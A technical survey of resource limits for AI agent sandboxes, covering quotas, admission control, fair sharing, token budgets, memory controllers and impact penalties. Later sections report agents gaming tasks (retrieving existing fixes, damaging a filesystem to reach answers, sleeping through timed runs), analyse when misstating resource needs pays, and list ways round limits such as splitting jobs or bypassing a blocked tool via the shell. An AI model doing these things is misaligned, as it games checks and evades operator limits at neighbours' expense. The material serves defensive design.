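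With *r* = 10 and *b* = 100, a sandbox can make at most 700 requests in a minute, but 100 of them can arrive at once. A thousand sandboxes with full buckets could therefore send a package mirror 100,000 requests at once, even though their combined long-run limit is 10,000 a second. To prevent this, the operator can put another bucket, shared by all the sandboxes, in front of the mirror.

A rate limit does not bound the number of open connections, because that also depends on how long each one lasts. Even at a low rate, abandoned connections can eventually fill a connection-tracking table. A cap on connections prevents this by refusing new ones while existing ones continue, but the cap can be uncomfortably low. If 3,200 sandboxes share a table with 262,144 entries, the operator can guarantee each sandbox only 81 entries.

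A time limit bounds how long a sandbox can hold any of these resources. DeepSeek's sample request stops a sandbox after 300 seconds of inactivity, but a runaway loop is never inactive, so it needs a limit on total running time. A tight limit is hard to set. Huang and colleagues found that the median container on DSec lived for 17.4 minutes, but 1% lived for more than three hours. A limit long enough to spare 99% of containers would let a runaway loop continue for at least ten times the median lifetime.

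The limit also has to end the right process. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a background task's ID number refers to a wrapper around the process, so the agent's software can report that it has stopped a task that is still running. On Linux, writing "1" to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file is more reliable because it ends every process in the group, including any that are just starting.

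### A ceiling, a reserved minimum and a safe machine

All these limits are ceilings, which stop one tenant from taking more than a set amount. Ceilings are easy to confuse with two other guarantees. A reserved minimum means a tenant can always get a certain amount, whatever its neighbours do. Safety of the whole means the tenants together can never need more than the machine has.

Suppose a machine has capacity *C* and its tenants have ceilings *L*₁ to *L*ₙ. The machine is safe if

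*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ ≤ *C*

The ceilings then also give each tenant a minimum, because the others cannot take what is left for it:

minimum for one tenant = *C* − the sum of everyone else's ceilings

If sixteen sandboxes on a 64 GB machine each have a 4 GB ceiling, fifteen of them can use at most 60 GB, which leaves 4 GB for the sixteenth (ignoring the kernel's own memory use). If the operator adds a seventeenth with the same ceiling, the other sixteen could use all 64 GB, so each sandbox's guaranteed minimum drops from 4 GB to zero. The forty sandboxes in the earlier example had ceilings but neither of the other guarantees.

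Linux does not warn the operator about this. According to the kernel documentation, every combination of limits is valid, so an operator can give a hundred sandboxes a limit of 4 GB each on that machine. However, the kernel rejects an attempt to reserve the same processor for the exclusive use of two groups.

Keeping the total of the ceilings within capacity is expensive. If each of the 380,000 sandboxes that one unit of DSec ran at its peak reserved the four cores and 4 GB in DeepSeek's sample request, together they would need 1.52 million cores and about 1,500 TB of memory. DeepSeek would need about 8,100 servers instead of 160, and most of their processors would be idle. Reserving only the memory would take roughly 970 servers, still six times as many as it has. Actual requests vary, so these figures are rough.

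A less resource-intensive arrangement reserves a small minimum for each sandbox and sets a higher ceiling. In Linux, `memory.min` protects a sandbox's memory from reclaim up to a chosen amount, but does not set memory aside in advance. A sandbox that uses 0.2 GB of a 1 GB reservation leaves the other 0.8 GB available to its neighbours, and the kernel has to recover that memory when the sandbox needs it. If the kernel cannot free any unprotected memory, it starts killing processes.

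When memory runs out, the kernel kills the process with the highest out-of-memory score, even if that process is in a sandbox that has stayed within its reserved minimum. An operator using `memory.min` directly would have to adjust the scores to match the reservations, as Kubernetes does.

An operator can protect a sandbox's disk access with `io.latency`, which sets a target response time. When the sandbox misses its target, the kernel slows down neighbours that have looser targets, if necessary to one disk request at a time. The disk stays fully available while all sandboxes meet their targets, but the kernel acts only after the protected sandbox's disk requests have become too slow.

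Even when resource limits add up to less than capacity, they protect only the resources they cover. They do not prevent competition for processor caches, and they do not cap the kernel work that earlier container studies found to be uncounted.

### Refusing work at the door

An operator who overcommits can still refuse new sandboxes when a machine is nearly full, which is called admission control. Counting each sandbox's ceiling can keep the machine from running out, but it leaves as much capacity idle as reservations do. The operator can fit more sandboxes by counting only current use, but that doesn't account for their later growth. For example, suppose a 64 GB machine is using 50 GB and admits ten sandboxes that start at 0.5 GB each, bringing its use to 55 GB. It would run out if three of the new sandboxes grew to 4 GB each.

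DSec checks current capacity in two places. The first is a central placement service, which picks a machine for each new sandbox using measurements it refreshes periodically. Thousands of requests can arrive in less than a second, so these measurements are soon out of date. Each copy of the service adds its own recent placements to its estimates, but not those of the other copies, so several copies could send sandboxes to the same machine.

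Central estimates of a machine's resources can be outdated, so software on each machine makes the final decision about whether to admit a sandbox. It checks the machine's actual state and refuses the sandbox if a critical resource is short, and the placement service then tries another machine. Huang and colleagues call this final admission authority. It prevents outdated estimates from overloading a machine, but a sandbox can still use more resources after it is admitted.

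A full cluster can sometimes send new work elsewhere instead of rejecting it. When DeepSeek's own machines pass 80% utilisation, DSec sends some new container requests to rented cloud machines. In one unit, about 200 of these machines absorb roughly 30% of the peak overflow. They can run only containers whose files DeepSeek has already copied to the cloud, so other containers must stay on its own machines.

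DSec puts different users' sandboxes on separate machines, which contains resource spikes as well as kernel crashes but wastes capacity. If one user's sandboxes fill 1.2 machines, other users cannot use the spare capacity on the second machine. Separation also doesn't protect sandboxes belonging to the same user from each other, and a training job with 32,000 sandboxes may have only one user.

Quotas do little to prevent kernel crashes. DSec's access controls apply even to agents running as root, but Huang and colleagues say these controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs.

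### Dividing several resources fairly

Admission control decides whether a sandbox can start, but not whose sandbox should start next. For a single resource, the usual rule is max-min fairness, which gives every user an equal share and divides any part of a share that a user doesn't need among the others. Three users would each get a third of a processor, but if one wanted only 20%, the other two would get 40% each.

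This is harder with several resources, because one user may need mostly memory and another mostly processors. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a scheduler that calculates what fraction of the total supply of each resource a user has. The largest of these fractions is the user's dominant share, and the scheduler tries to make everyone's dominant share equal.

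In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, equal dominant shares require

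2*x*/9 = *y*/3, so *y* = 2*x*/3

The tasks need *x* + 3*y* processors, which equals 3*x* and cannot exceed 9, so the largest allocation is *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. User A gets 3 processors and 12 GB of memory, and user B gets 6 processors and 2 GB. Each has two-thirds of its dominant resource, and 4 GB of memory remains unused.

A scheduler can reach this result without solving any equations. It repeatedly starts a task for whichever user has the smaller dominant share.

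| Next task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors used | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

Splitting the cluster in half would give each user 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for two of A's tasks or one of B's. Dominant Resource Fairness therefore gives both users more than a private half of the cluster would. In general, it guarantees each of *n* users at least 1/*n* of some resource, as long as the user has enough work to use it.

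Dominant Resource Fairness also gives users no reason to exaggerate their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues compare it with a market in which users start with equal shares and trade. If B falsely claimed to need 2 GB per task instead of 1 GB, B's share of the processors would rise from 55% to 60% in the market, but B would gain nothing under Dominant Resource Fairness.

People exploit badly designed quotas. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, so some users ran pointless loops to raise their utilisation. In another system, which had separate quotas for two kinds of task, users disguised one kind as the other. An agent trained to maximise a score could learn similar tricks if more resources helped it score higher.

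Dominant Resource Fairness assumes that each task uses resources in fixed proportions. This assumption fits a batch of similar data-processing jobs better than a coding agent, which may use almost nothing while it waits and then several gigabytes of memory to compile a program. The scheduler can measure actual use instead of relying on requests, but it cannot easily take back memory when an agent's needs change. The method divides capacity fairly among users, but the machine still needs hard limits and admission control to prevent shortages.

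### Agents that start other agents

Many agents can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. If each sub-agent gets a fresh quota, an agent can multiply its resources by delegating. If an agent starts ten sub-agents and each of those starts ten more, the 111 agents can together use 111 times the original quota without any of them breaking a limit.

Cgroups prevent this inside a single sandbox. New processes join their parent's cgroup, and anything used by smaller groups created within that cgroup still counts towards its limit. A sub-agent that runs as another process in the same sandbox therefore shares its memory and processor quotas. But one sub-agent can starve the others, or cause the kernel to kill the parent process, unless the operator also gives each sub-agent a smaller limit.

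A sub-agent in a separate sandbox may be on another machine, where the parent's cgroup has no effect. DSec handles this with nested projects, each of which has a quota. An agent with permission can create subprojects, give them part of its project's quota and let others manage them. A subproject cannot have a larger quota than its parent, and nobody can grant permissions they don't have. People and agents follow the same rules, and projects can be nested several levels deep.

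A project quota limits total use across the cluster, so it does not protect any one machine from overload. A project could stay well within its quota while many of its sandboxes happened to grow on the same server, so DSec still needs the limits on each sandbox and the final check on each machine.

Coding agents that run directly on a developer's computer have much weaker controls. Li and colleagues checked such agents for 116 standard operating system mechanisms and judged 65 missing, including all six for resource accounting. They found no built-in limits on files, processes, memory or model tokens. An operator can still limit the whole agent's resource use with a cgroup. Their tests also showed that sub-agents inherit the parent's permissions, but most of the 116 verdicts come from documentation and analysis, not tests.

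An agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt such as "use no more than 4 GB", so the instruction is not a quota. Li and colleagues argue that software outside the model must enforce every limit and cover every route to the resource. In their tests, agents could use the shell to write to a file that the file-editing tool had blocked them from changing. Agents could bypass a storage limit in the same way if only the editing tool enforced it.

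### A budget for model tokens

Model tokens cost money and take up capacity on a model server that other agents may need. Operating systems have no built-in limit for them. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built one in *Bounded Autonomy*. It is designed to defend against attackers who make an agent waste tokens by controlling what it reads, such as web pages, tool outputs and error messages.

Their system divides each task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each subtask a budget once. Retrying, making a new plan or restarting under another name does not renew it. The budget is

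1.02 × the larger of the estimated need and the size of the first request

The estimate comes from the more demanding subtasks in normal runs. All model calls pass through a gateway. Before sending a call, the gateway reserves the most tokens that call could use. If an agent sends 20,000 tokens and the reply can be up to 16,000, the gateway reserves 36,000. If the reply is only 1,000 tokens, the gateway returns the unused 15,000 to the budget. Because the gateway reserves tokens before sending each call, parallel calls cannot together exceed the budget.

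The system keeps 10% of the task's total tokens for recovery. A subtask that runs out of budget or gets stuck can draw on this reserve, but the whole task is limited to three recovery attempts. The gateway also allows at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, stops each tool after 120 seconds and ends the task after 35 minutes.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 tasks, mostly customer service work for airlines, shops, banks and telephone companies. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no budgets. With a Qwen model and no attack, both versions completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack.

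| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Reduction | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool output padded to 512 KB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | −3 points |
| Four long messages that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | −14 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | +5 points |

The percentages vary mainly because the attacks increased token use by different amounts. The padded output multiplied normal use by five, while the false errors added only about a fifth, which left little excess use for the budgets to cut. With budgets, all three attacks ended at nearly the same level, slightly above 200,000 tokens, as expected if the ceiling works. Results for a DeepSeek model were similar, with reductions of about 74%, 14% and 8%.

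The changes of three and five points are only four to six tasks and could be chance. The 14-point drop in success, from 57% to 43%, is less likely to be chance. About 18 fewer tasks were completed, so the budget limited the cost partly by stopping agents that would otherwise have finished.

Across all attack strengths, agents with budgets completed 55% to 64% of their tasks if they could use the recovery reserve and only 21% to 31% if they could not. A hard ceiling with no exceptions would have stopped most of the tasks for which the attacker had merely increased resource use.

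This design needs a list of subtasks in advance and a trustworthy way to check that each is complete. A customer service system, for example, can check whether a refund appears in its database. A coding agent often discovers its subtasks as it works, so its budget would probably have to cover the whole job. Token budgets also don't protect the host machine, since a compiler can fill the machine's memory without using any model tokens.

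## Why do fixed limits fit AI agents badly, and what can replace them?

An operator usually sets a single quota for a sandbox's whole life. This works for a typical cloud server, whose peak memory use is only two or three times its average. But a coding agent may need 200 MB for several minutes, 4 GB for two seconds, and then 200 MB again.

### How coding agents use memory

In a study published in February 2026, Zheng and colleagues measured 144 runs of the coding agent Claude Code, recording memory and processor use once a second. In 111 runs the agent used GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on the same machine. In the other 33, on a subset of the same tasks, it used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

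The agent's commands added short bursts of memory use to a steady base of about 185 MB. The most extreme task, on a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average. The least demanding task peaked at 197 MB. Memory use could change by 2.9 GB between readings, so the true peaks may have been higher than recorded.

The size of a burst depended on what the command did. Git commands, which manage versions of the code, added 13.5 MB on average. With Haiku, one in twenty test runs added more than 518 MB. The amount of text the model wrote was almost unrelated to peak memory (a correlation of −0.14).

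With Haiku, 98.5% of bursts above 300 MB occurred during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the time. With GLM, only 67.3% of such bursts occurred during tool calls, so a controller that acts only during those calls would have missed about a third of them.

Agents also ran the same tests repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues counted a "retry group" whenever an agent issued the same test command at least three times in a row, ignoring other kinds of tool call. These appeared in 85% of Haiku's tasks and 97% of GLM's, with up to 56 repeats. Many were probably ordinary work, since programmers also rerun tests after each change. But earlier runs sometimes left memory occupied, up to 502 MB.

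Past runs predicted future ones poorly. When the researchers ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time.

### Why a single limit wastes memory or kills the task

For the medical imaging task, a memory limit set at peak use would have left about 93% of the reserved memory unused on average. A limit set at average use would have killed the first large test run. Any limit in between would also have killed it eventually, unless the agent found a way to use less memory. Memory still held from earlier test runs makes the choice harder, because a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for the fifth.

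A soft memory limit avoids killing processes, but a single limit for the whole sandbox applies the same threshold to a small Git command and a large test suite. It can also make the kernel take memory from the agent's own software, even when a test caused the shortage.

An agent usually loses more than a web service when it is killed, because a web service can keep its data in a separate database and restart. In these runs the agent's software ran inside the container, so killing the container would have erased the agent's accumulated context. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of total task time.

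How long a sandbox takes to start depends largely on the platform. The slow starts came mainly from how the container software prepared very large images. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that took a median of 2.2 to 3.7 seconds to create a single sandbox. *TenonAgent* keeps the conversation outside the sandbox, so it can delete an idle sandbox between commands and rebuild it later. In tests with live agents on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, it did this about 397 times per run, at roughly two seconds each, with no visible loss of accuracy. A kill in the middle of a command still destroys that command's progress.

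Amazon has kept fixed limits in its Sandman service. Each sandbox reserves its full limit, by default two processors and 8 GB of memory, and Amazon does not overcommit its machines. In sampled training runs, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. One type of machine has enough processors for 46 such sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. The service still created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, so fixed limits can work at scale if the operator will pay for idle memory.

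### A guaranteed amount and a higher ceiling

An operator can also set both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher level at which the system kills the container. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, measured how much the gap between them matters. The company had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

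Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system had used that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the upper limit, so even a momentary spike could kill a container. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no ceiling at all.

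| Ceiling | Tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but did little to raise scores, because most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely from there cut errors by 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4. More than half of that gain must therefore have come from agents solving problems they had previously failed without crashing.

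In one task that required fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing large data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models implemented the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which used much less memory. A model's score therefore depended partly on whether its usual approach fit within the limit.

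The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that test designers specify the resource guarantee and the kill threshold separately for each task, and set the gap between them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a page of notes on the benchmark, reports that Anthropic used a threefold ceiling when it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

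Terminal-Bench applied the method to time, processors and memory in version 4.0. Its maintainers gave the tasks far more resources than they should need, then chose limits that would not affect the scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration experiments. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so the new resource settings may not account for the whole improvement. They treat any change to an agent's resources as a change to the test, so everyone has to run it again.

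These settings make scores more reliable, but they don't protect a shared machine, because the higher limits can still add up to more memory than it has. An eight-hour time limit also lets a stuck agent hold its memory for eight hours. Generous limits suit a test of what a model can do, but a shared platform also has to consider what other workloads on the machine need.

### A separate limit for each command

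Zheng and colleagues designed a controller, AgentCgroup, that sets limits for individual tool calls. It works in four steps:

1. **Separate the command.** A small program intercepts each shell command and runs it in a new cgroup inside the agent's own cgroup. It records the command's peak memory and duration, then removes the new cgroup. A limit on a test run therefore leaves the agent's own software alone.
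2. **Ask the agent.** Before the call, the agent can declare that it expects to need a lot of memory or only a little. The controller sets the command's soft limit accordingly. The declaration is optional.
3. **Slow the command inside the kernel.** If a command exceeds its limit, the kernel delays its further requests for memory. If the shortage gets worse, the kernel can freeze low-priority commands until the pressure falls.
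4. **Explain a failure.** If a command dies or cannot continue, the controller adds a plain-language message to its output. The message gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller job, such as running fewer tests.

The third step runs in the kernel because an ordinary monitoring program is too slow. It needs tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and change a limit, and an agent's command can take up a great deal of memory in that time. AgentCgroup uses eBPF, which loads small, checked programs into a running kernel. When Zheng and colleagues built AgentCgroup, the memory controls it needs were still awaiting approval by Linux's developers.

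Freezing a command stops its memory use from growing but does not free the memory it already holds. If several half-finished commands each need more memory than remains, freezing some of them may not leave enough for any to finish. The system then still has to move some of the commands' data to disk or end one of them.

### How well the controller worked

Zheng and colleagues tested the AgentCgroup controller on three replayed sessions, one with high priority and two identical ones with low priority. Without the controller, a memory shortage killed one of the low-priority sessions, but with it all three finished. The controller delayed the low-priority sessions 239 times, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer.

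In a second test with slightly more memory, the researchers measured how long the high-priority session waited for memory. The 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceeded, fell by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

Only one more process survived. No live agent took part, so none declared a need or read a failure message, and the second and fourth steps remain untested. Each low-priority session also peaked only 6 MB above its 400 MB soft limit, so the test did not cover a command that needs several times its allowance.

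*TenonAgent* tested that harder case with its own version of AgentCgroup. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, a batch of scientific data tasks took 293 minutes under AgentCgroup, 43 minutes with no control, and 8 minutes under TenonAgent. AgentCgroup did prevent out-of-memory kills, but commands that needed more than 400 MB kept hitting the soft limit, so the kernel spent its time trying to free memory that they would soon need again. Raising the limit let too many memory bursts overlap, which caused crashes.

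Li and colleagues also built a version of AgentCgroup and found that it performed much like plain overcommit. Depending on the workload, only 52% to 84% of its tool calls finished within 10% of the time they needed on a reserved machine.

Both results come from researchers promoting a rival system, and neither version matches the original design exactly. *TenonAgent* describes sorting tasks into high and low demand in advance, whereas the original design asks the agent before each call. Still, a 400 MB limit per command is also fixed, so it can be set too high or too low, though on a smaller scale.

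### Making commands wait

A controller can also delay a command before it starts. An agent usually can't distinguish this from a slow model or a slow command, and once the command starts it can run at full speed. Li and colleagues' system, TideSand, holds back the model's response until the machine has room for the tool call it contains. For processors, the rule is

measured use + recent reservations not yet in use + the new call's reservation ≤ 70% of capacity

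TideSand bases each call's reservation on the highest use in the sandbox's last three calls. A call can start only if it keeps the total below a threshold, which is 39.2 cores on the 56-core setup the researchers used. If current commands use 30 cores and recent ones have reserved another 4, a call that reserves 5 can start, but one that reserves 8 has to wait. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation, with little loss of timing accuracy. When the researchers rescored finished programs under TideSand, the scores differed from those on a reserved machine by an average of 4%, compared with 77% under overcommit.

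In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the waiting time on a much smaller machine, with 4 GB of memory. Their system requires the agent to declare how much memory, processor capacity and disk speed each command will need. They ran 75 command-line tasks under three policies.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Start everything at once | 64 | 3,392 s |
| Reserve each task's peak | 75 | 6,837 s |
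| Delay individual commands | 75 | 3,254 s |

Delaying commands took about as long as starting everything at once, but all the tasks succeeded. Zou and colleagues have not yet reported repeated runs, so the small difference in time may be due to chance.

*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) used a similar queue on a developer's own computer, without administrator rights. With the queue, twelve simulated agents on a 15.3 GB machine stayed just under a budget of about 7.5 GB and used no swap. Without it, they filled the machine's memory and used about 2 GB of swap. The queue let at most about five agents run at once, and Muku did not measure how much longer the work took. If a shortage becomes severe anyway, MemMux records the state of an agent's unsaved code changes before killing it.

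An agent with a deadline loses time while it waits in the queue, and a login or network connection may expire. A command that needs a lot of memory can also wait indefinitely while smaller ones run first. TenonAgent prevents this by gradually setting aside memory for the oldest large command.

All these systems need an estimate of the resources a command will use. Zheng and colleagues were sceptical of predictions from past runs, but *TenonAgent* combined past use with the text of the next command, and its estimates were off by only 94 MB on average. It identified 83% of the commands that would need more than about 1 GB. When the researchers replaced this predictor with one that mostly overestimated, the batch took nearly twice as long, but nothing ran out of memory. A predictor that missed sudden spikes caused two out-of-memory events.

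### Honest mistakes about resource needs

An agent plans its own commands, so it could estimate their resource needs better than an outside predictor. So far, agents' estimates have been poor. Across 1,573 commands, the memory needs that agents declared to ToolSched were off by 420 MB on average. The estimates were probably mostly too high, because many commands use little memory and an estimate cannot be too low by more than the command actually uses.

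ToolSched corrects the declarations using recent history:

corrected need = declared need × the geometric mean of (actual peak ÷ declared need) over the last 256 commands

If agents have typically declared four times what they used, a request for 2 GB becomes 0.5 GB. This correction cut the average error to 43 MB.

Agents sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate the resources they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate the budget they would need to finish a task. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all twenty combinations of model and task type. On attempts that eventually failed, the models usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget. But in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that newer models mostly overestimated how long a task would take them. An operator would therefore need to correct the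 estimates separately for each model and resource.

### When a false declaration pays

An agent might also misstate its needs for its own benefit. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues tested for this, but each system's rules determine which false statement would help the agent.

| System | Benefit of overstating | Benefit of understating |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCgroup | A higher limit and less throttling | None |
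| ToolSched | Less risk of being stopped in a shortage | An earlier start |
| TideSand | None, since it uses measurements | None |

AgentCgroup does not penalize an agent for declaring a high need. If every agent did so, the controller would have no low-priority commands to slow down, and the machine would behave as if it had no controller.

In a queue, understating pays if

time saved by starting early > chance of being stopped × time lost if stopped

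Suppose an honest declaration means waiting ten minutes. If a false one lets the command start now but carries a 20% chance of losing five minutes' work, the expected loss is one minute, so lying saves nine minutes on average. This calculation leaves out any harm to neighbours, because the agent doesn't bear it.

ToolSched tries to stop the command responsible for a shortage. It chooses the one with the highest value of

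(memory used − memory declared) ÷ seconds since the command started

This can pick the wrong command. If one agent declared 0.5 GB for a command that has used 2 GB for a minute, the command's score is 25 MB per second. If another agent declared 2 GB for a command that reaches 2.1 GB after two seconds, that command's score is 50 MB per second. ToolSched stops the second command, even though it is only 0.1 GB over its declaration and the first is 1.5 GB over. ToolSched then puts the stopped command back in the queue with a larger reservation, so neither agent loses much besides time.

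The correction for past errors could also hurt agents that request the right amount of memory. The tasks in the experiment averaged about 26 commands each, so a history of 256 commands probably covers several agents. If most of them request four times what they need, an agent that accurately requests 2 GB would get a reservation of only 0.5 GB, which would give it a reason to exaggerate too.

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules under which honesty is the best strategy. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a standard result for requests that the system either accepts or rejects. Honesty is best if raising a bid never turns an acceptance into a rejection and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have been accepted. If that lowest bid is 6 credits, an agent that values the resource at 9 pays 6 whether it bids 9 or 20,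 so exaggerating gains it nothing. An agent that values the resource at 4 could win by bidding 7, but it would then pay 2 credits more than the resource is worth to it.

As an alternative to prices, *Credit Fairness* (2026) describes a way to divide a shared pool so that users gain nothing by overstating or understating their demand.

The benefit of such rules depends on how scarce the resource is. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) finds that users gain most from exaggerating their demands when scarcity is moderate. In a severe shortage, nobody gets much. An overcommitted machine is often moderately short of resources.

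Language models may not respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested agents in auctions where honest bidding was the best strategy, and found that whether they bid honestly depended on the model. Prices also work only if agents have a reason to save credits. An agent trained solely to finish its task would spend all the credits it had, so the operator would have to limit how many it received.

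Checking declarations can help. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses occasional audits to make honesty more rewarding when a scarce resource is allocated based on agents' own reports. Memory is easier to audit than most things because a cgroup records each command's peak use. A platform could deduct the larger of the declared and measured amounts from each project's budget. Overstating would then use up more of the budget, and understating would save none of it, although a project might still understate its needs to start sooner. This rule would also penalise honest mistakes, which are currently large.

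For some narrow tools, the platform can calculate an upper bound on memory use instead of trusting a declaration. *SkillEffect* (2026) does this before letting a tool run. All 15 test runs, on five kinds of data file, stayed within their bounds. Each bound was about 80 MB, but runs on four of the five kinds used only about 15 MB. An agent's arbitrary shell commands would be much harder to bound in advance.

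### Getting around a limit

An agent under pressure to finish might also look for a way around a limit, since agents readily take shortcuts that raise their scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at software repair tasks and found that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. DeepSeek's agents damaged a filesystem while trying to reach protected answers.

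These agents were looking for answers rather than memory, but an agent has a similar incentive to get around a memory limit that keeps its tests from passing. It could split a large job into several commands that each stay under the limit and run them at once. AgentCgroup can contain this with a limit on the agent as a whole. TenonAgent's predictor reads the text of a command, so an agent might get a low estimate by putting a heavy test run inside a script with a harmless name.

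Time limits can lead to similar behaviour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an outside service to find out when their runs would end. These agents apparently came from internal OpenAI runs. The pair also ran their own tests, in which they told agents to work for a set period. GPT-6 Astra kept to the requested time better than the other models, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish early and then slept. A sleeping agent still occupies memory that its neighbours could use.

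An agent that obeys a limit may still do worse work. AgentCgroup's failure message suggests a smaller job, but running only some of the tests to save memory may miss a bug. If training rewards finished tasks and counts killed ones as failures, it could favour agents that test less as well as agents that write code that uses less memory. Operators could tell the two apart by running the full test suite after the agent has finished, in a sandbox with enough memory.

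## Can an agent be trained to limit its own impact on others?

Quotas restrain an agent without changing its objective. A developer could instead add a penalty to the training objective for harming the agent's neighbours.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) is an early source of this idea. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes its warning that an objective focused on one part of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent with such an objective, such as a coding agent rewarded only for passing tests, might cause a major disruption to gain a tiny advantage in its task.

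Amodei and colleagues regarded side effects as a stand-in for a more basic concern, harm to others. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes their reasoning that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But the best-known methods that followed measure how an agent changes the world or its own options, without measuring the effects on anyone else.

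### Subtracting impact from the reward

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's actions change the world. The baseline is the case it compares the world with, often what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form:

training reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

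The weight β sets how much impact matters compared with the task. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's shortest path runs through a vase. In another, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. If breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1 and β is 10, the penalty in either case is 10 points. A robot that would lose only 2 points for the extra time does better to walk around the vase. But if the omelette earns 50 points, the robot still does better to make it. A ban on all irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would stop the robot from making the omelette.

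Impact measures are attractive mainly because the designer does not have to name each thing the agent should avoid damaging, such as vases or eggs, and nobody could list them all in advance.

### Why the baseline matters

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and its task gives it no reason to touch the sushi. But once the person eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state, and the agent is penalized for a change it did not cause. Agents trained this way took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

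On a shared server, this baseline would penalise an agent for connections its neighbours opened. If the agent had enough permissions, it could raise its score by ending the neighbours' processes.

A better comparison is with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so there is no penalty. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own useful work. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, an agent could earn its reward for restarting a crashed database and then crash it again.

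The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened had it skipped only that action. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, partly because it guarantees that an agent receives no penalty for doing nothing.

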